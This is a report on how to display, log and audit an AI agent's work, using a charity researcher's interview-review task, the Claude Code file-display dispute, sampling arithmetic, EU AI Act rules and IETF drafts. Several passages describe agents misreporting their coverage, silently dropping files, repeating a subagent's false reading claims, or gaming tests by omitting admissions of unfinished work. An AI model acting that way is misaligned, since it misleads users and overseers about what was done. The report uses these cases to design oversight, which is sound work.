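A record of the agent's work helps the charity researcher only if she looks at it, and she is unlikely to read 200 log entries to check an eight-page report. The designer of the display has to choose what she sees first and what stays hidden until she opens it. In February 2026, Anthropic and users of Claude Code, its coding agent, argued in public about this choice.

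### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file as the agent read it, with the number of lines. Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a summary such as "Read 3 files" and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. Users had little warning. The entry on these summaries in Anthropic's changelog for 27 January (Anthropic, 2026) mentions only a change of tense, from "Reading" during the work to "Read" afterwards, and Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.20 use the same wording.

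Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the change on the forum Hacker News. When Claude Code launched, it could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Longer runs contain more tool calls, and users often complained that the output was overwhelming. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window with little space and a single font size, and some terminals display text slowly. Cherny wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest, which designers call progressive disclosure. Anthropic's staff used the new display for more than a month before its release. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but he gave no figures and conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some.

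Many of the users who replied had relied on the file names to steer the agent. One chief technology officer pointed out that files mentioning payments may belong to different parts of a business, and wanted to see in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place before turning to other work. Another user stopped the agent when it began to search a whole directory for something that context compaction had removed, and would have preferred the agent to ask. A third had often seen the model write that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them.

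Others asked what anyone could do with the line "Read 4 files". One said an animated spinner would be just as informative. Cherny answered that he wanted users to have some understanding of the agent's work and that Anthropic might be able to hide more as models improved.

The change was hardest on a screen-reader user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who has to listen line by line to text that sighted users can skim. The old display gave the file names and little else. The new one offered a choice between "no information" and "all information", because the detailed view also included the agent's reasoning and the full contents of files. Cherny replied that Anthropic had changed the detailed view, called verbose mode, to fix this.

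Verbose mode now showed the file paths, and a second shortcut opened everything else. Many users did not realise that the name had a new meaning, and Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode. One user had scripts that saved the old verbose output as a log and expected to have to rebuild it. A change to the display should never affect what the harness records, so display and recording need separate settings.

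Anthropic made further changes within days. Version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, showed the current file or search pattern under the summary while the agent worked. Version 2.1.47, a day later, put search patterns in quotation marks and fixed a progress indicator that had shown too many tool calls.

Some developers built their own tools to show the information Anthropic had hidden. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch, puts the file names back in brackets after the count. Its page cites a GitHub complaint with 184 reactions. Another developer built claude-devtools, which, according to Sawers, reconstructs the agent's actions from logs that Claude Code already stores on the user's computer.

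Users of other products also disagree about how much to show. In *Love the new finding information in codebase UI!*, a user of Cursor, a rival coding tool, praised a display that collapses search results to keep them from filling the conversation. In *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, other users complained that Cursor left out file names, and someone who replied on the forum treated this as a fault to diagnose.

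The dispute is good evidence of what some experienced users did with file names. It provides little evidence of how common those users were, because people who are content with a display seldom join a thread about it. Neither side measured whether users who saw the names caught more mistakes.

### What a count leaves out

The researcher's agent read 30 of her 40 transcripts at least in part. Here is how much she could learn from four versions of the summary:

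| Display | Can she see that something is missing? | Can she see what is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| "Read 30 files" | Only if she remembers the total | No |
| The names of the 30 files | Only if she compares them with the folder | Only after comparing them |
| "Read 30 of 40 files" | Yes | No |
| "Read 30 of 40 files", with the names of the other ten | Yes | Yes |

A count without names or a total cannot show what the agent left out. Restoring the old display would have satisfied many of the developers, but it would have given the researcher only the second row of the table. A coding agent has no reason to open every file in a large codebase, so its user mainly worries that it is reading the wrong one, which a file name is enough to show. The researcher wants the agent to read everything she supplied, and a list of opened files does not include the ones it missed.

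The researcher also needs the information later than the developers did. They wanted to interrupt a run in its first seconds, and the change in version 2.1.45 helps someone who is watching the screen, but she comes back after twenty minutes. By then, the summary lines would show only counts. *Show File in Collapsed Read* tries to fix this, but when the agent has read more than three files, the patch shows only the last file's name and the number of others. For her run, it would show one transcript and "+ 29 more".

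### A display in four layers

A display for the researcher could have four layers, from a single line to the complete log:

| Layer | What she can do with it | What she would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-line coverage statement | See at once whether the agent left anything out | Which transcripts it left out |
| List of exceptions | Decide what to read herself or send back | Mistakes about transcripts the agent did read |
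| Claims linked to passages | Check a particular sentence | Anything the report does not mention |
| Full log on request | Find out what happened at a particular step | Problems she does not know to look for |

The coverage statement belongs at the top of the report, above the findings:

> The agent read 22 of 40 transcripts in full and 8 in part. It did not open 8, and the software could not convert 2 to text.

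The harness should generate this line from the status of each transcript, because agents often misstate their own coverage. The line should appear even when the agent has read everything. Otherwise, a missing line could mean either that the review was complete or that the check failed to run.

Developers may also be under pressure to make agents say less about unfinished work. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that users really dislike it when Claude Code reports that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. Her team is building tests to catch this kind of behaviour. The users presumably object to the agent stopping before all five parts are done. But if a test is carelessly designed, a model might pass it by leaving out the admission instead of finishing the work. A statement from the harness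 would still show that parts were unfinished.

Below the coverage statement comes the list of exceptions. The file numbers and percentages here are invented, and the researcher asked only about council homes:

| Transcripts | What happened | Recorded reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 29, 33, 35, 40 | Not opened | None | Send the agent back |
| 5, 27 | Not converted to text | Scanned pages | Run text recognition |
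| 9 (12% read), 26 (20%), 8 (31%), 18 (48%), 14 (55%), 31 (64%), 22 (70%), 36 (85%) | Read in part | None | Finish reading, starting with 9 |
| 17, 24, 38 | Not opened | Private tenants | Confirm against the tenancy list |

The unopened files with no recorded reason come first, since the researcher knows least about those, followed by the exclusions that she can confirm in a minute. The 22 transcripts that the agent read in full need only a link at the bottom. This order also helps people who use a screen reader, because they hear the most urgent file numbers first.

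An exceptions list can become as long as a log if the agent does very little. In one OverclaimBench run, the agent touched only one of 240 files, and nobody would read the names of the other 239. The display should then group the untouched files by folder and reason, show how many are in each group, and let the reader expand a group to see the names.

In the third layer, each claim links to its passage, and a small label should show the researcher whether software, a model, a person or nobody has checked the link. Without the label, an unchecked link looks the same as a checked one. A citation may reassure readers who never open it, even if the link is wrong.

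The supplier of an agent can test for this with its own users. It could give one group a report without links, a second group the same report with correct links, and a third group a version in which several links lead to the wrong passages. It would record which links people open, ask how far they trust the report, and count the wrong links they notice. If people trust both linked versions equally, and more than the version without links, the links raise trust even when several are wrong. The supplier should run this test before it describes citations as a safeguard.

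The full log should be a file the researcher can search, because a display may not work well for long runs, which are also the hardest for a user to reconstruct from memory. One user in the dispute complained that the shortcut for Claude Code's detailed view showed only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest took another shortcut. Anthropic's changelog for 5 March lists a fix for the same view, which had frozen for many seconds in long sessions with many file edits.

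### How many claims to check by hand

The researcher can estimate how well the report is sourced by checking a random sample of its claims. If a share *p* of the claims is badly sourced and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds at least one bad claim is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each claim she draws is sound with probability 1 − p, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10% of the claims are badly sourced and she checks 20, the chance that she sees only sound ones is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. She therefore has about an 88% chance of finding a problem. The table gives the result for other cases:

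| Share of claims badly sourced | 10 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

The formula treats the report as if it had a very large number of claims, so it slightly underestimates the chance of finding a bad one. In a report with 80 claims, eight of them bad, checking 20 different claims gives about a 91% chance of finding at least one bad claim.

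The 88% chance of finding a problem is too optimistic, because it holds only if the reader recognises every bad claim she checks. If she notices only half of them, the share of claims she would flag falls from 10% to 5%, and her chance of finding a problem drops to 64%. She could easily miss claims that cite the right tenant but the wrong repair.

The sample also has to be random. The formula does not apply if the researcher checks the first 20 claims, or the 20 that surprise her. Nor does it apply if she picks two pages and checks every claim on them, because bad claims may be concentrated where the agent relied on one subagent's poor notes. Software can number the claims and draw the sample after the agent has finished the report, so that the agent cannot take more care with the chosen ones.

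Finding 20 sound claims does not show that the whole report is sound. If the true error rate were 14%, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. The researcher can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 14% with the usual 95% confidence, but she can't rule out a rate of 5% or 10%. To rule out rates above 5%, she would need to check 59 claims and find no errors. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 error-free claims, which is more than most reports contain.

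Finding errors doesn't measure the error rate precisely either. If two of the 20 claims are bad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Two bad claims are enough reason to send the report back, but they are a poor basis for comparing two agents.

A random sample also makes every claim equally likely to be checked, however important it is. The claim that most tenants waited more than three months may decide whether the charity starts a campaign, but a random sample of 20 from 80 claims would miss it three times out of four. The researcher should check the claims that matter most to her decision and draw the random sample from the rest.

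### Why unopened files need their own sample

Checking the report's claims, even all of them, will not tell the researcher what is in the transcripts the agent never opened. If one of these, transcript 33, describes a contractor who demanded cash, the report will contain no claim about it for her to check. She has to sample the unopened transcripts themselves.

Suppose that two of the five unexplained transcripts contain something that would change the report. If she reads two at random, she has a 70% chance of finding at least one of these. If only one transcript matters, her chance is 40%. With so few files, it makes more sense to read all five or send the agent back.

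Sampling is even less useful when one important file lies among hundreds. If an agent left 400 documents unopened and one of them contains a note that the nightly backup fails, someone who reads 20 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A sample can show that unopened material often contains relevant information, but someone or something has to read the rest to establish that it contains nothing serious.

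The results of the two samples should be reported separately. If 20 claims and five unopened transcripts were combined into "We checked 25 items and found one problem", readers couldn't tell whether the problem was an error in one of the report's claims or the omission of something in a transcript.

### Logs that reassure without being read

A long log can make an agent's work look thorough to someone who never reads it. The number of entries is a poor measure of thoroughness, because an agent that opens transcript 7 five times creates more entries than one that opens it once. The researcher may also assume that somebody else has read the log, or that an agent would not misbehave while software is recording it.

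People who start out checking carefully may also stop as the agent improves. In Willison's interview, Wu recalls that she used to read every permission prompt (a request to approve an action) with extreme care. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar says he no longer remembers pressing "yes", because Claude Code now has a mode that approves many actions automatically. Both attribute the change to better models, which they have a commercial interest in promoting. They may well be right, but the spot-check table shows that at an error rate of 1%, someone who checks 20 claims finds nothing wrong more than four times out of five. That person may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, even though a report of 200 claims would still contain about two bad ones.

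A display can at least avoid suggesting that a review took place. Beside the link to the log, it could show "200 entries, not reviewed" until a named person records what they checked. It can also block approval when users can't see everything they are approving. In a later release, Anthropic changed one of Claude Code's permission screens so that users cannot approve a previously blocked tool call unless they can read the call in full, so a screen too short to show all of it prevents approval. The charity's software could require the researcher to open the exceptions list before she marks the report as final. She might still click through the list without reading it, but she could no longer claim that she was never shown it.

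In the test by Dai and colleagues, human readers missed most of the altered records even though they knew what to look for. The charity researcher would not know what to look for.

### A second model as the reader

A model can read a 200-entry log in seconds, so it is tempting to hand over the whole job. Whether this helps depends on how often the model misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. The rates that Dai and colleagues measured make it possible to estimate the effect. Suppose that the charity has 100 records and someone has altered ten of them:

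| Reader | Altered records flagged (of 10) | Clean records flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.5 | 37.8 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 52% |
| Three people, by majority | 3.7 | 9.0 | 29% |

With Gemini, the charity would have to investigate 46 records to find eight or nine altered ones. With Claude, it would investigate about nine but miss half of the altered records. If alterations were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The models were tested on careful forgeries, so these figures do not apply directly to other kinds of review. They still show why a supplier should report both how often its model misses altered records and how often it flags unaltered ones, since a model could avoid all misses by flagging every record.

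The charity can rely less on the model by using ordinary software to compare the log with the manifest and find every unopened transcript, which requires no judgement. The model is more useful for questions that software can't settle, such as whether the agent said it would read all the interviews and then abandoned that plan, or whether its reason for skipping a file makes sense. For each problem it reports, the model should cite the log entry, and the software should confirm that the entry exists. The researcher can then quickly dismiss false alarms.

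If the researcher checks only the items that the model flagged, she will learn how many flags were false but not how many problems the model missed. To estimate the number missed, she also needs to check a random sample of the entries or claims that the model passed. The arithmetic for spot checks applies to this sample too.

Anthropic's gradual move to automated code review offers a model for introducing such a system. According to Wu in Willison's interview, people at first reviewed every change to Claude Code. Over more than six months, the team identified groups of files for which the automated reviewer was catching every issue, and stopped human review for those. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests the reviewer must pass. The people responsible for the most critical code still review every change to it by hand.

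The charity could start in the same way, by having a person and a model review the same logs and comparing their findings. But this process would be weaker for logs than for code. A team may learn that its reviewer missed a bad code change when the program visibly fails, but an overlooked interview causes no such failure. The charity would therefore have to create its own test cases, for example by removing a transcript from the agent's input and seeing whether the reviewer notices that the agent still claims full coverage in its final report.

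The reviewing model can also repeat the fault it is supposed to detect, by reading only the first part of a long log and reporting no problems in the whole. The harness should therefore measure how much of the log reached the model and show that figure next to the model's verdict.

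## Writing the requirement into laws, standards and contracts

The charity researcher can use a manifest, a log and a list of exceptions only if the supplier of her agent provides them. A law could require this, a technical standard could set the format, and a contract could give the charity a remedy when a record is missing. Existing laws and draft standards deal mainly with logging actions. A buyer who also wants a source for each claim and an account of every file given to the agent has to require both in the contract.

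### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product they cover, such as a lift. An agent working on the charity's report on repairs would probably belong to neither group, but one that helped a council decide which tenants qualify for housing support would probably come under Annex III.

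Article 12, whose 2024 wording appears in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
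- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor how it operates.

For remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face, Article 12 also sets out what the logs must contain at a minimum. DATUREX (2024), a German data protection consultancy, reproduces the list: the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

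Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep logs. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, which here would be the charity. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that is a financial institution keeps them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26, which Springlex also reproduces, sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

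Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls. If the charity used a high-risk agent that ran on the supplier's servers, the charity might have no logs to keep, and these rules alone would not entitle the researcher to a copy of the supplier's logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for Annex I products, instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards meant to help providers comply and the national arrangements for supervision were late. Anyone who copies the 2024 wording into a contract should first compare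 it with Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments.

### What an event log leaves out

If the charity's agent did count as high-risk, the harness could log the 26 transcripts that the agent opened in the first run, and the supplier could keep that log for six months. The log would not include the other 14 transcripts. Article 12 also doesn't require a link from the sentence about waiting times to a passage in an interview.

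A lawyer could argue that Article 12 also covers what the system left out. If an agent skipped half of an applicant's documents before it recommended refusing housing support, the omission could affect that person's rights, and the log is supposed to help identify such risks. The argument is plausible for decisions about individuals, but a provider could also read Article 12 as covering only what the system did, so a buyer shouldn't depend on the broader reading.

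The biometric rule comes closest to source attribution, because the log must identify the database and the input that matched. But the log must include the input only when a search finds a match, so it could meet the rule and still not show which faces the system searched for without success, much as a list of citations doesn't show which interviews the agent left out.

Other rules have a similar gap. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) reviews eleven laws, standards and guidance documents, then proposes a format for agent records. It sorts the logging requirements into eleven categories, including timestamps, the identity of whoever acted, retention and protection against tampering. None of the categories covers the source of each claim or a count of the supplied material.

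Two of the documents they reviewed deal directly with AI records. ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification in April 2025 that requires operators to log system and user actions and to keep an audit log of changes to the standing instructions a model receives. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, advises that logs should, where possible, be "sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process" behind an output. A log that met this advice would show what the model received but not which input supports which sentence, and the model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer.

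### Two drafts for a common format

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to it. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress". A draft is not an adopted standard, so a supplier that promises to follow one is committing to a text that may change or expire.

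*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and signatures are optional. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, wants records to contain as little private data as possible, so they hold only hashes of a tool's arguments and results, and any readable text has to go in a separate system. In August 2026 he added rules on when to write a record. If a policy blocks an action, for example, the record of that decision must exist before the action could have run, because a refusal written down afterwards doesn't prove that anything stopped the agent.

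Birkholz and colleagues propose a fuller record, which in the February 2026 version has five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Entries keep the tool's arguments and output in their original form, and a signature covers the whole record. Another part records which lines of a file the agent wrote, though Birkholz and colleagues had not yet tested it on real sessions.

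Here is what the researcher could learn from a record in each format:

| Question | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which transcript did the agent open? | Only a hash of the request | Yes |
| What text did the tool return? | Only a hash of the text | Yes |
| Which subagent did the reading? | Yes, through linked sessions | Yes, if the software nests the entries |
| Which transcripts did nobody open? | No field for this | No field for this |
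| Which passage supports a claim? | No field for this | No field for this |

Both formats allow extra fields, so a supplier could store the manifest in the opening record and each item's final status in the closing record. Because these fields would be the supplier's own addition, other companies' software might not be able to read them.

Neither draft has become a standard. The IETF's status page for the first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission. The second version is dated 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027. Birkholz and colleagues issued their second version on 31 August. Both drafts still have an author's name in their file names, whereas drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally have names starting with "draft-ietf". In slides for an IETF meeting, which share the title of their draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*,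 Birkholz and colleagues noted that the IETF had no standard for such records. They also promised "cryptographic proof" that the recorded behaviour is the actual behaviour, which is too strong, because a record may already be false when it is signed.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may also publish a separate standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC DIS 24970. Birkholz and colleagues list it as still a draft.

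The legal references in these drafts need checking. Sharif's August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act fully applies, although the Omnibus had already changed the dates for high-risk systems. It puts the six-month rule in Article 12 instead of Article 19. It also cites Article 12(2) for a duty to follow recognised standards, but the adopted wording contains no such duty.

### How long to keep the record

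Minimum periods vary from six months to two and a half years:

| Rule or proposal | Where it applies | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| PCI DSS | Card payments | 12 months, with 3 months immediately accessible |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | 12 months in active storage and 18 in cold storage |
| Sharif's recommendation | AI agents | 12 months if high-risk, otherwise 6 |
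| Birkholz and colleagues' recommendation | AI agents | 12 months |

The PCI DSS and FedRAMP periods come from the summary by Birkholz and colleagues, so an organisation under either scheme should confirm them in the original rules.

Six months could easily be too short for the charity. If it published its report in January, a landlord might first challenge a figure in August. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site by the developer of a logging tool, gives the example of a dispute 18 months after the event. The charity could keep the log entries for as long as people are likely to rely on the report, and set a shorter period for the interview text, which is more sensitive. That period should still outlast the time when challenges are most likely.

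### A specimen requirement

The sample contract wording below is this report's own synthesis and has no legal status. It is for a customer who supplies a fixed set of material and the company that supplies the agent.

1. Manifest: Before the agent starts, the customer fixes a list of every supplied item, with an identifier, a size and a hash. The supplier does not alter the list.
2. Harness-written log: The harness records every tool call, its arguments, its outcome and the text that the model received from it. The agent has no means of editing this log.
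3. Subagent records: The harness keeps the same log for every subagent and records which agent started it.
4. Final statuses: At the end of the run, the harness gives every item on the manifest exactly one status, with a reason for any exclusion, and prints the totals at the top of the report.
5. Claim links: Every factual claim about the supplied material links to a passage, a calculation or a logged search. The report labels any link that software added after the agent had written the claim.
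6. Outside knowledge: The report marks every claim that relies on web pages, the model's training or anything else the customer did not supply.
7. Integrity check: At the end of the run, the supplier sends the customer the final hash of every log and a program that can recompute it.
8. Access: The supplier gives the customer the logs and the stored text in a documented format within five working days of a request, and keeps each for the period agreed in the contract.

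The contract also has to define its terms. It could define "read in full", for example, to mean that every line of an item reached a model. Without such a definition, nobody can tell whether the supplier has complied.

| Clause | Failure it catches | Test for compliance | When a lighter version is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The service rejects a file and nobody notices | Supply a file that the service cannot accept and look for it in the final account | For three short memos, list the file names in the request |
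| Harness-written log | The agent misreports its own work | Copy the traffic between harness and model in a trial run and compare it with the log | If nobody will need the exact text later, log only file names and line numbers |
| Subagent records | The main agent repeats a subagent's false claim to have read a file | Trace one finding back to the subagent that read the passage | If the harness blocks subagents, state this in the log |
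| Final statuses | The agent silently drops a file | Make one file unreadable and check that the report lists it by name | If the user wants a single fact, list the opened files and state that the search was partial |
| Claim links | The cited passage does not support the claim | Have a person check a random sample of claims | For a first draft, link only figures and quotations |
| Outside knowledge | General knowledge passes for a finding | Supply interviews that never mention damp and see whether the report claims that tenants complained of it | If the user asked for general background, put one notice at the top |
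| Integrity check | Someone edits or shortens the log | Change an entry in one copy and delete the last entry in another; the program must reject both | If the log stays on the user's computer and nobody else relies on it, keep an ordinary file |
| Access | Only the supplier can read the record | Have an outsider request the log and find a particular entry | For a free service, show the exceptions and provide the log on request |

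Sharif's draft is more permissive than the specimen about who writes the log. It allows agents to record themselves at its two lowest trust levels and only recommends an independent recorder at higher levels. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that operates the log signs each entry with a key the agent does not control. This protects the log from tampering by the agent but not by the platform.

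The clause on outside knowledge is the hardest to enforce. The harness can log a web search, but it cannot log when a model relies on something from its training. Software can at least check that every factual claim has either a link or a mark. A claim with neither should not appear in the finished report.

The contract should treat a gap in the review as a breach only if the supplier hides it, and should count disclosed gaps as unfinished work. If the supplier loses its fee whenever the agent misses a file, it has a reason to conceal the omission, or to have the agent open every file and read only one line. The charity would do better to pay for a partial review that is reported honestly and have the supplier finish the rest.

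The more harm an error in the report could do, the stricter the clauses should be. Someone who wants a summary of three memos for her own use needs little more than the file names and a line showing how much the agent read. The tenants' report could affect a public campaign, so it justifies all eight clauses. A council that uses an agent to help decide who receives housing support should add a second log that the supplier does not control, and have a person check every claim that counts against an applicant. The manifest and the final statuses are worth keeping in nearly every case because they need only ordinary software.

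A small charity usually can't renegotiate the terms of a commercial subscription, but it can ask about the eight clauses before it chooses a supplier. A council or a large funder could include the clauses in a tender.

### Cost, confidentiality and compliance on paper

Suppliers may object to the cost, though the available estimates of the time and storage needed to write the log are low. In the first version of his draft, Sharif puts the extra time at about two milliseconds per signed record, or 0.4 seconds for a run with 200 entries. An agent that produced 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year. These are Sharif's own figures, and his records contain no source text, so a log that also stored the text would be larger.

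People's time is the greater burden. At three minutes a claim, checking the 59 claims needed to rule out an error rate above 5% takes about three hours. That is hard to justify for every report when an agent produces one in twenty minutes. The customer can reserve the full test for choosing a supplier and for major changes to the model or the harness. For an ordinary report, she can check the most important claims and a small sample of the rest.

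The objection about confidentiality is stronger, because a full log duplicates the tenants' interviews. Sharif's hashes reduce this risk, but the researcher then needs a second store of text to read the log. Readable entries with the text stored separately, as in the earlier entry for transcript 8, are a better compromise. The customer already has the interviews, so returning that text to her reveals nothing new, provided the supplier sends it securely. Suppliers may also want to protect their own instructions to the model, which they can leave out because the specimen covers only the text that the model received from tools.

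Critics may also expect suppliers to comply only on paper, and the first version of Sharif's draft shows how this can happen. Its compliance checklist for the AI Act includes the rule that a biometric log must identify the database the system searched, but it matches this rule to fields for the agent's identity, software version and model name. A supplier could fill in all three and tick the box without identifying the database.

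The Futurium post on Article 12 makes the related argument that a record only its operator can vouch for is documentation, not evidence. Its author wants outsiders to be able to check each record without the operator's software, and numbers the entries so that a missing one is obvious. This is good advice, although Article 12 does not require it and the author is promoting a tool that works this way. Numbering doesn't show when the agent never opened a file, so the specimen includes a manifest.

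The best protection against compliance that exists only on paper is to run the specimen's tests on a folder of planted material. A supplier that knows the test folder can prepare for it, so the customer has to keep changing the material. Several housing charities could share this work if each prepared one folder of invented interviews and they exchanged folders, without showing them to the supplier before the test.
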